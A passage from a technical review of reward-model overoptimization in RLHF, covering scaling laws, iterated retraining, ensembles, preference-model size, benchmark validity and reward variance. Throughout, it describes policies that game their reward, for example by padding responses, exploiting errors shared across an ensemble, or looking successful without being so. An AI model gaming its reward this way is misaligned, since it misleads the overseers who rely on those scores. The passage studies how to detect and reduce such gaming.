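| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The last two formulas fit far worse, but it is hard to tell from these data whether $\log M$ needs the square root, because $\log M$ only runs from 6.4 to 12.6 and the square root is nearly a straight line over that range. For the 0.6B proxies, the formulas with and without the square root fit about equally well. For the larger proxies with exact labels, however, a statistical test favored the square root.

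Encouragingly, the fit holds even though the assumption of bell-shaped gold scores failed on the four prompts the team examined, where the scores were skewed. But the fits cover the peak's height, not the divergence at which it occurs, so the advice about $K$ rests on the theory. The team also used no human labels and trained no policies.

### Retraining on fresh comparisons

If a preference model fails on responses unlike those in its training data, the obvious remedy is to retrain it on comparisons of the current policy's responses, as Anthropic did about weekly in 2022.

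Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies for this. Divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of $d/k$, with a new proxy for each, and assume that the coefficients stay the same and that distances add up. The total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

which is $\beta d\log k$ more than a single round achieves. With $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $d = 5$, four rounds raise the gain from 2.4 to 3.8. Retraining doesn't recover the losses to noise that are built into $\alpha$. The formula can't hold for large $k$ either, as the researchers point out. It puts the peak after $k$ rounds at $k$ times the height of the original, so enough rounds would make a policy as good as anyone liked.

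Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the proxy reward model over four rounds. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. They varied which comparisons they trained the new proxy on and which weights the policy started from.

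Retraining helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score fell below the initial policy's level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, whichever comparisons the team had used. Training each proxy on only the newest comparisons prevented the collapse, but pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, so both freshness and quantity matter. Some of the improvement may simply come from passing the 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues needed to get much beyond guessing, since the first round had only 1,000.

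The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. This is far from the steady growth in the formula.

The formula also assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, which was the worst choice. Overoptimized policies were hard to recover because their responses had lost variety and gave later rounds little useful data. In the third and fourth rounds, the average gold score never rose above zero. Restarting from the initial policy each time was the most reliable approach, even though it discards the previous round's policy training. Starting from a blend of old and new policies produced steady improvement and worked better with the larger proxy, but it couldn't recover the worst runs either.

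### Ensembles

Fresh comparisons cost money every round. A cheaper idea is to train several preference models on the same comparisons and be suspicious when they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five at a time, identical except for the random starting weights of the new scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the scores in three ways:

- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
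- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose five preference models score one response 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 4.8, and all five score another response 1.5. The first response has the higher mean, 1.8 to 1.5, because one model overrates it. The second response ranks higher when responses are compared by their lowest scores, 1.5 to 0.9. It also ranks higher, 1.5 to 0.67, when uncertainty is penalized by subtracting 0.5 times the variance of the scores from their mean.

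The team used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion, and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. In most tests, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With this setup, they also reproduced the general shape of Gao and colleagues' curves on open models. At N = 12,500 with 44-million-parameter proxies, all three kinds of ensemble beat single models, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores showed no overoptimization, but the mean score showed it when the labels were noisy, as the example suggests it might.

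Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The two conservative ensembles reduced it, but they eliminated it only when the team added a KL penalty of 0.01, which barely lowered quality. A single preference model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which made the policy noticeably worse.

Ensembles remained useful as the proxies grew. With noisy labels, responses chosen by an uncertainty-weighted ensemble beat those chosen by single models of the same size 74% of the time at 1.3 billion parameters and 58% of the time at 44 million. Adding members beyond four or five made little difference.

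#### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement reveals only the mistakes that some members avoid. If each member's error has variance $v$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of the mean has variance

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With five members and a correlation of 0.5, this is $0.6v$, and with a hundred members it is still just over $0.5v$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policies. Training against a growing ensemble approaches training against the gold model if the errors average out to zero, but overoptimization persists if the members share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also points out that disagreement between judges gives no warning of an error they all make.

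In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds, at each of three sizes up to 3B parameters, and used human comparisons to build five preference models from each copy. All 25 preference models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when choosing the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more often and tended to overrate the same responses. This difference in agreement remained in the larger models.

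An ensemble therefore works better if its members come from separate pretraining runs, which few developers can afford. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a model's scores for a prompt. This constant can differ between models, so the lowest of five scores may be meaningless. To fix this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that keeps the scores in each pair centered on zero.

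Even the more varied ensembles missed some flaws. In one case, every member gave a good score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. Policies trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats, and summarizers trained on quality judgments wrote overly long summaries.

Drawing an ensemble's members from different model families does not fully prevent a policy from exploiting it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on the average verdict of four evaluators: the policy itself and three models from other developers. Its accuracy on school math problems improved at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising. Using the lowest of the four scores, a more cautious rule than averaging, might have delayed the decline.

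Both remedies also rely on the labels being correct. The labels in the gold-model experiments are correct by definition, but human labelers may choose a response that only appears to be what they want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their study. They cite a robot hand from OpenAI's early work on human feedback that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the labelers can't tell the difference, another round of their comparisons will reward the same trick, and so will every member of an ensemble trained on them.

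## How large must the preference model be compared with the policy?

No fixed ratio has emerged. In 2022 OpenAI trained a 175B policy with a 6B preference model, and people strongly preferred the result to the original model. NVIDIA has since trained policies with a preference model five to nine times their size. In direct comparisons, policies trained with a larger preference model have usually been better than those trained with one their own size. The gains were modest, however, and on one test of chat quality the policy trained with the smaller preference model scored higher.

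### Why the ratio might matter

The argument for a small preference model is that judging is easier than writing. A reader can tell that one summary is clearer than another without being able to write either. The preference model's task is also narrower, since it only has to rank the policy's responses.

The argument for a large preference model is that a stronger policy finds more of its errors. Judging a response is easier than writing one only if the response's quality is apparent. Checking a claim about chemistry can take as much knowledge as making it, and more capable policies can write more convincing wrong answers. Suppose a weak policy produces a convincing false proof once in a million attempts and a strong one once in a thousand, and the preference model scores such proofs above correct ones. Best-of-100 sampling then returns a false proof about 0.01% of the time with the weak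 policy and nearly 10% of the time with the strong one.

Both sides can agree that a more accurate preference model is better for any given policy, but they disagree about whether the preference model must grow with the policy. If it must, a preference model that is good enough for a small policy will not be good enough for a large one. An experiment can test this only if it varies the size of the policy as well as the size of the preference model.

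### Early choices at OpenAI and Meta

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a single 6B preference model that OpenAI used for InstructGPT policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B. OpenAI also tried 175B preference models, which could potentially predict labelers' choices better but were less stable to train. PPO uses a value function to predict, partway through a response, what reward the finished response will earn. OpenAI started the value function from the preference model's parameters, so an unstable preference model would have been a poor starting point.

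The other reason for using a 6B preference model was to save compute. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 operations per parameter to process or generate a token and about 6 to train on it. For each token, generating it with a 175B policy takes 2 operations per parameter, processing it with the initial policy for the KL penalty takes 2, and training the policy on it takes 6, for a total of 10 × 175 billion, or 1,750 billion operations. A 6B preference model (2 per parameter) and a 6B value function (2 + 6) add only 60 billion. At 175B each, they would add another 1,750 billion and double the total. This rough count leaves out the ordinary web text that OpenAI mixed into the final training.

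In preliminary experiments, 6B preference models also led to "equally strong" policies, though the paper gives no figures for this. Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3, its base model, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with well-chosen examples. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of this advantage.

A policy 29 times the size of its preference model can therefore improve a great deal, at least over a short run. OpenAI trained each policy for 256,000 episodes with a KL penalty of 0.02, 20 times Anthropic's. The law that Gao and colleagues later fitted to reinforcement learning implies that weak and strong preference models produce about equally good policies early in training and that the difference appears later. OpenAI may have stopped before a larger preference model would have made a visible difference.

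*Llama 2* (2023) describes larger preference models, with up to 70B parameters, the same size as the largest chat model. Meta built them from checkpoints of the chat models so that they would have the same knowledge. The paper argues that a mismatch in knowledge could lead the preference model to favor hallucinations, or invented facts.

Suppose someone asks for the year of an obscure treaty. If the preference model hasn't learned the year, it can't score a correct answer above an invented one, and it may score both above an honest "I'm not sure." The policy then learns to name a year whether or not it can produce the right one. A preference model that has learned the year can score the invented one lower. But if both models come from the same checkpoint, they probably share its factual errors, and the preference model can't correct those.

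Meta also reduced the need to train small policies directly against a preference model. It sampled several responses per prompt from only the 70B chat model, picked the ones the preference model scored highest, and fine-tuned the smaller chat models on them. A small model could therefore benefit from a large preference model's judgments without generating the candidate responses itself.

### Anthropic's split-data experiment

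Having people compare versions of a policy throughout training is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues devised another way to detect when a policy starts exploiting its preference model:

1. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained separate preference models on each, at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.
2. They trained policies of the same seven sizes against preference models from one half (the "train" models).
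3. During training, they also scored the policies' responses with preference models from the other half (the "test" models), which had no influence on the policies.

One set of runs trained every policy against a 52B preference model, and a second set trained each policy against a preference model the same size as the policy.

The two halves' scores agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples, they separated, and the train model scored the policy's responses higher than the test model did. A simple model shows how to interpret the gap. Write the two scores as

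$$r_{\text{train}} = q + s + e_{\text{train}}, \qquad r_{\text{test}} = q + s + e_{\text{test}}$$

where $q$ is the true quality of a response, $s$ is the error that both preference models make, and each $e$ is an error that only one of them makes. Training raises $r_{\text{train}}$ by any available route, including responses with a high $e_{\text{train}}$. Nothing pushes the policy towards a high $e_{\text{test}}$, so that error should average out to about zero. The gap between the two averages is then roughly the average of $e_{\text{train}}$, the part of the score that comes from exploiting one preference model's own mistakes.

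Errors that both models share don't show up in the gap between the train and test scores. Suppose the train score rises by 2.0 points, of which 0.8 comes from better quality, 0.7 from shared errors and 0.5 from the train model's own errors. The test score then rises by 1.5 points, so the gap is 0.5, but the train score overstates the real improvement by 1.2. The gap is therefore only a minimum estimate of the exploitation.

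Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. Shared errors were probably common, because both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, who seldom checked facts. Two preference models of the same size presumably also started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that preference models with the same pretrained model tend to overrate the same responses.

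Policies trained against preference models of their own size eventually scored poorly under the 52B test model, while those trained against a 52B preference model scored better. Larger test models also separated better policies from worse ones more sharply. The team concluded that larger preference models are more robust.

Several things weaken this result. The 52B test model may favor policies trained against a 52B preference model, because the two preference models are likely to share errors. Nearly all the comparisons contained responses from 52B models, so the small policies wrote text unfamiliar to every preference model. Training was unstable for some of the small policies, and the team cut some runs short. The team also limited responses to 32 tokens, about two dozen words, which leaves little room for the long, padded answers that policies often use to exploit a preference model.

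No policy in the experiment was larger than its preference model. The results suggest that a small policy benefits from a preference model much larger than itself, but they can't show whether OpenAI's 6B preference model was too small for a 175B policy.

### A larger preference model for a 9B policy

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9B policy against 9B and 32B preference models that shared the same training data. About 40% of that data came from general chat, and the rest from mathematics and programming. The preference models were trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss for chat, and on labels marking each answer right or wrong for the other two subjects.

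The table gives the percentage of problems that the policy solved after PPO training, with either 4 or 16 sampled responses per prompt. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The last column averages the four benchmarks.

| Preference model | Responses per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
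| None (before PPO) | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 45.6 |
| 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 47.6 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 49.2 |
| 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 48.5 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 49.6 |

The 32B preference model gave better results than the 9B one on all four benchmarks, with both PPO and GRPO, however many responses the team sampled. The average advantage was between 1.1 and 1.7 points. The 32B model gave better results with 4 responses per prompt than the 9B model did with 16.

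Using these preference models to pick the best of several responses improved the results far more than training the policy on their scores did. The training method therefore missed much of the improvement that the preference models already made possible, and a larger preference model can't fix that.

On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the policy did clearly better with the 9B preference model. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have fitted noise in the human comparisons. This is plausible, since the right-or-wrong labels for mathematics and code contain much less noise than people's preferences. Another possibility is that AlignBench rewards length and formatting, so a preference model that relies on them less would train a policy that scores lower there, as happened with some of the tests in WorldPM. The experiment has no human ratings to show which policy people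 would have preferred.

### NVIDIA's comparison from 7B to 72B

For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained one 7B reasoning policy against four preference models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters. The largest was about ten times the size of the policy. The preference models' RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 to 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2, so the 72B model made about 40% fewer errors on that test than the 7B model.

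The policy trained with the 72B preference model scored highest on Arena Hard after a correction for style. The score of the policy trained with the 7B model depended heavily on this correction, which suggests that much of its apparent improvement came from presentation. The training curves support this, since the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses under the 7B model, while response length was much more stable under the 72B model.

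Accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, was about 3% higher with the 72B preference model than with the 7B one, while results on programming benchmarks were within 1% of each other. Unlike Hou and colleagues, NVIDIA therefore found the clearest benefit in chat quality. The correction for style and the larger range of sizes may each explain part of the difference between the two studies' findings.

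Training against the 7B preference model was also prone to collapse. The team extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps with three techniques: a KL penalty, a loss that gives long and short responses equal weight, and a function that squeezes all rewards into the range from −1 to 1. Adding the last technique raised the policy's Arena Hard score from 48.7 to 50.8, but the style-corrected score fell from 46.6 to 45.8 and AIME25 accuracy fell from 53.2% to 51.2%. These differences are small and could be noise, but they are what one would expect if the longer training had mostly improved the style of the responses.

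When the team used the 72B preference model with a different policy, training was stable without any of these techniques and the results were slightly better, so the final Nemotron-Cascade recipe has no KL penalty.

A large preference model also required less additional compute here than it would have for OpenAI in 2022. GRPO doesn't need a value function, so the preference model only processes each response once. By the earlier rule of thumb, a 7B policy performs about 56 billion operations to write a token and learn from it, and a 72B preference model performs 144 billion to process one. But this policy reasons at length before it answers, and the preference model processes only the final answer. If the answer is a tenth of the text, replacing a 7B preference model with a 72B one raises total compute by only about 23%. A generative judge that writes out its own reasoning would need much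 more compute.

### Does a larger policy need a larger preference model?

These experiments either kept the policy at one size or never made it larger than its preference model. Hou and colleagues also varied the policy's size, from 9B to 200B parameters. With a 32B preference model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

Larger policies probably gained less from training because they started out better and had less left to gain. The shrinking gain could also suggest that a larger policy needs a larger preference model, but the gain shrank even with a 200B preference model, and no policy was larger than that. Gao and colleagues also found that a 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B one, and the 6B policy didn't exploit the preference model any faster.

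In later experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a 4B policy kept improving with larger judges, up to 14B. These results are harder to interpret, because they don't by themselves show that judging is harder than writing.

The most direct support for scaling the preference model with the policy comes from *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the largest model in its Nemotron 3 family. It describes policies that increasingly exploited weaknesses in the preference model as they became larger and more capable, particularly when the preference model was smaller or less capable. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict reduced the problem, but many failures remained. The report gives no figures, so readers cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of longer training or different data.

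### What developers do now

NVIDIA responded by building a judge from the version of Ultra saved after supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the company's choices in four reports from December 2025 to June 2026.

| Report | Policy | Preference model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, December 2025 | 8B and 14B | 72B, outputs a score |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano*, December 2025 | The smallest Nemotron 3 model | 235B generative judge |
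| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, March 2026 | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | The same kind of 235B judge |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, June 2026 | Ultra | Generative judge built from Ultra |

The preference model used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra is as large as Ultra itself. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes Ultra as the largest of the three Nemotron 3 models.

These models are harder to compare by size than earlier ones because many are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The 235B judge uses 22 billion parameters for each token. NVIDIA's newer Nemotron 3.5 Super uses 12 billion of its 120 billion, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). The total number of parameters probably matters more for a judge's knowledge, and the number used per token for the cost of running it.

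For smaller policies, NVIDIA could build the preference model from an existing larger model. A developer training its most capable model usually has nothing larger to start from, so in practice the preference model can be at most the same size as the policy, and any further improvement has to come from something other than size. For Ultra, NVIDIA enlarged both the preference model and its training data, so any benefit can't be credited to model size alone.

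NVIDIA also trained Ultra's chat specialist in several rounds, testing the policy after each one and collecting data on the weaknesses it found. The judge can follow written principles when it compares two responses. If a policy has become too wordy, for example, the team could add a principle favoring brevity instead of retraining the judge.

Academic experiments often use a preference model and a policy of the same size. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, pairs policies of 1B to 3B parameters with preference models of equal size. The gold model has to be stronger than the preference model it checks, so the researchers replaced an 8B gold model with GPT-4.1 Nano when they moved to the larger policies. Using equal sizes is convenient for comparing training methods, but it can't show whether a smaller preference model would have been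 enough.

The recent industrial evidence comes from a single company, so it doesn't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use for their current models. OpenAI used a 6B preference model in 2022, but that is weak evidence of what it does four years later.

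## Does a more accurate preference model always train a better policy?

A more accurate preference model does not always train a better policy. Accuracy predicts fairly well how much a preference model improves best-of-N, where the model only has to rank finished responses. It predicts the results of policy training less well. Low accuracy is usually a sign of a bad preference model, but among good ones, the more accurate model has sometimes trained the worse policy. This is partly because of how researchers measure accuracy, and partly because training depends on more than how the model ranks responses.

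### How researchers test preference models

Most published accuracy figures for preference models come from public benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the most widely used one. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse response. Some pairs consist of working code and buggy code, and others of a refusal and a compliant answer.

The best models soon scored so high on the original RewardBench that they had little room to improve. Even the 7B preference model that NVIDIA tested for Nemotron-Cascade scored 92.0. Some developers had probably also tuned their models to the benchmark, since *RewardBench 2* reports that scores on the old and new versions agreed less for outside developers' models than for the team's own.

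The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most come with one good response and three bad ones, and the preference model must score the good one highest. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that beats any single bad response 90% of the time would beat three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. (They aren't quite, because all three involve the same good response, so the real figure would be somewhat higher.)

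One part of the benchmark has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A preference model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and by more than the right answers' scores differ from each other. Otherwise, training might mostly teach a policy to give the same right answer every time.

Researchers still use both versions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests its judges on each but leaves out the questions with several right answers because those questions don't suit judges that pick a single winner.

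### Do better scores lead to better policies?

The direct test is to train policies with different preference models and ask people which policy they like best. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using nine preference models that had scored well on RewardBench. An 8B Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each preference model chose the best response to each prompt, and the team paired it with another of the 16. They then trained a copy of the Llama model on each preference model's pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained models without knowing which was which.

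| Preference model used for training | Size | Policy's Arena score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Athene | 70B | 1216 |
| Athene | 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 | 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias | 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 8B | 1189 |
| None (the original Llama model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork, built on Llama | 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork, built on Gemma | 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340B | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy would beat the worst about 56% of the time, and four of the nine preference models produced no improvement that voters could detect. The largest preference model ranked last. The 20B InternLM2 model trained a clearly worse policy than the 7B one, even though it was more accurate (63% vs. 60%) on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer.

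RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. Frick and colleagues' own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), combines 16,038 Arena votes with answers that a program can check, and its best measures reached a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' scores. Plain accuracy on the votes predicted the results better than any of the more elaborate statistics.

The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain. With nine preference models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team found the correlation by comparing many measures. The benchmark's votes also came from the same website as the votes on the policies, so the benchmark may reflect the tastes of Arena visitors in particular. The team found that a preference model's results on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the policy's score better than its average result did, perhaps because a policy can exploit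 a weakness on any kind of prompt.

#### Accuracy predicts best-of-N better

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, replaced human voters with gold models, which let them compare many more cases. They trained ten preference models from the same 8B base model, swapping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model then took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which made 90 combinations. For each one, they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy achieved:

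$$\frac{\text{gain in gold score when optimizing the proxy}}{\text{gain in gold score when optimizing the gold model itself}}$$

The proxy's accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, but the ratio still varied a lot at any given accuracy.

The usual measure of calibration error barely predicted how well the policies performed. Its correlation was 0.17 with the best-of-N results and 0.06 with the PPO results. Testing each preference model on more than two responses per prompt improved the predictions slightly.

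Wen and colleagues also considered what accuracy should predict in the noise-only case described earlier, with bell curves for both quality and error. Accuracy $A$ then determines the correlation $\rho$ between score and quality:

$$\rho = \sin\big(180^\circ \times (A - 0.5)\big)$$

Best-of-N with the proxy gives a share $\rho$ of the quality gain that a perfect preference model would give. Only a share $\rho^2$ of the rise in the proxy's own scores reflects better quality.

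| Accuracy | Share of the perfect gain | Share of the score's rise that is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 31% | 10% |
| 70% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 81% | 65% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

In this idealized case, a developer needs to know only a proxy's accuracy, though each extra point of accuracy helps less than the one before. The real proxies didn't follow the curve closely. With one gold model, quality hardly fell for any proxy as N grew. With another, it fell for nearly all of them, including proxies about as accurate as those tested with the first. Noise alone can't cause such a fall, so the proxies must have systematically overrated some responses, and accuracy doesn't measure how much they overrated them.

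*RewardBench 2* has the largest comparison, covering 113 preference models. Their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results on seven other tests, where each model picked the best of 16 responses. The study also used 17 of the models to train 8B policies with PPO. Among preference models built from the same starting model as the policy, those with very low scores produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones.

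#### The test pairs matter as much as the models

A low correlation between a preference model's accuracy and the policy's quality can also mean that the accuracy test is bad. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 preference models on mathematics, where a correct answer is clearly better than a wrong one. It measured each model's overoptimization in best-of-N with up to 1,024 responses. The measure was the area between the curves for the proxy score and true quality, divided by the area under the true quality curve. It correlated with the results of both PPO and best-of-N.

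They then tested the 14 models on 16 versions of a benchmark, which all used the same math problems and differed only in the responses and the scoring rule. The table shows the share of variation in overoptimization that the test scores explained ($r^2$) for each of two policies.

| Correct responses | Wrong responses | Math policy | General policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by people (as in RewardBench) | One from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
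| Human solutions rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Human solutions rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Accuracy on RewardBench's math problems is a poor predictor of policy quality because of how the benchmark is built. Its correct solutions are written by humans and average 219 tokens, while its incorrect ones are written by machines and average 407, so a preference model can pick the right answer by length or style without following the mathematics. That doesn't help during policy training, when every response is machine-written. When the right and wrong answers looked alike and came from many models, accuracy predicted policy quality well.

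However, the benchmark design that best predicted overoptimization was not the one that best predicted PPO results. One design had an $r^2$ of about 0.9 with overoptimization but 0.74 with PPO results, while another exceeded 0.83 with PPO results. Kim and colleagues therefore warn against designing benchmarks to match a single measure.

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, freeze a preference model and train a small classifier on its hidden states to recognize six qualities, such as harmlessness and correctness. They report that the classifier's accuracy correlates strongly with PPO results. On the easier version of their test, a 2B preference model averaged 74.6% and a 13B one 74.4%, though the two differed in base model and training data as well as size.

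### Why a perfect ranking can still train slowly

Better tests can't remove every difference between accuracy and training results. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while most reinforcement learning also uses their sizes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that this can matter a great deal. The quantity they study is the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt:

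$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two responses drawn independently from the policy. If the responses the policy is likely to write all get nearly the same score, the variance is close to zero.

To see why this slows training, take a policy so simple that it has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each response, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. The slope that training follows is

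$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. A response becomes more likely only to the extent that it scores above average. If every score is close to the average, almost nothing moves.

#### Three responses, three scorers

Suppose a policy gives responses A, B and C to a prompt with equal probability, and their true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0. The average quality is 0.5. Three preference models score the responses as follows.

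| | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance | Average quality after one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True quality | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | | | |
| Flat scorer | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 3 of 3 | 0.0003 | 0.502 |
| Spread scorer, wrong about B and C | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 of 3 | 0.187 | 0.547 |
| Spread scorer, wrong about A and B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.187 | 0.541 |

The last column shows the result of adding each response's slope to its $\theta_y$ once. One step with the scorer that confuses B and C improves the policy about 21 times as much as one step with the flat scorer, even though the flat scorer makes no mistakes.

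The two spread scorers have the same accuracy and variance, and after one step they look almost equally good. If training continues without a KL penalty, they lead to very different policies. The scorer that swaps the two worst responses produces a policy that always writes A, for a quality of 1. The scorer that swaps the two best produces a policy that always writes B. Its quality first rises above 0.5 as C disappears, then falls back to 0.5 as B replaces A. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure how far apart the scores are or which responses the preference model gets wrong.

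#### The theorems and the experiment

Razin and colleagues prove that for language models in general, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

$$\Big(\text{average variance over the training prompts}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the preference model's own score. The proof shows that low variance makes the slope small and keeps it from growing quickly, so training that starts slowly can't speed up soon.

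For the simple kind of policy in the example, they also show that training with a perfectly accurate preference model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores a single excellent response far above all the others. These cases are deliberately extreme. The theorem doesn't imply that accurate preference models tend to be flat, and accuracy still protects against overoptimization later in training.

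In the main experiment, the team used a 2.8B policy and an existing preference model, ArmoRM, as the gold model. They trained five preference models using ArmoRM's labels, some mainly on pairs of the policy's own responses and others on a public dataset of other models' responses. They also made a perfectly accurate but flat scorer by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. They put all the scorers on a common overall scale before comparing them.

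| | Trained only on the policy's responses | Half and half | Trained only on other models' responses | Flat but perfectly accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 66% | 64% | 59% | 100% |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | 63% | 76% | 76% | 100% |

The flat scorer improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate scorers. In the first passes over the data, training on one of the learned preference models improved the policy more than training on the gold model's own scores, although with longer training the learned model's benefit levels off sooner and can reverse. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain,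 at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial flat scorer, and each figure comes from only a handful of preference models.

The third column of the table shows a more common risk. A preference model trained only on other models' responses was 76% accurate on responses like those but 59% accurate on the policy's own. It would rank above the first column's model on a public benchmark, even though that model was better at judging the policy's responses, which is the task a preference model has during training.

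*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) had reported a similar pattern five months earlier. Judged by separate, highly accurate preference models, its policies performed best when trained with moderately accurate ones. The paper attributes this to more balanced and stable training, which it infers from how KL divergence changed. Razin and colleagues cite the result as evidence that accuracy isn't enough. Their theory suggests a more specific cause, that the moderately accurate models may have separated the policy's responses better, but nobody has shown that this happened.

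### Does normalizing the rewards solve the problem?

GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group of responses, so in the three-response example the small gaps between the flat scorer's scores no longer weaken its training signal. Its scores of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and one step now raises average quality from 0.5 to 0.63. The scorer that confuses B and C raises it only to 0.62 because its ranking is less accurate.

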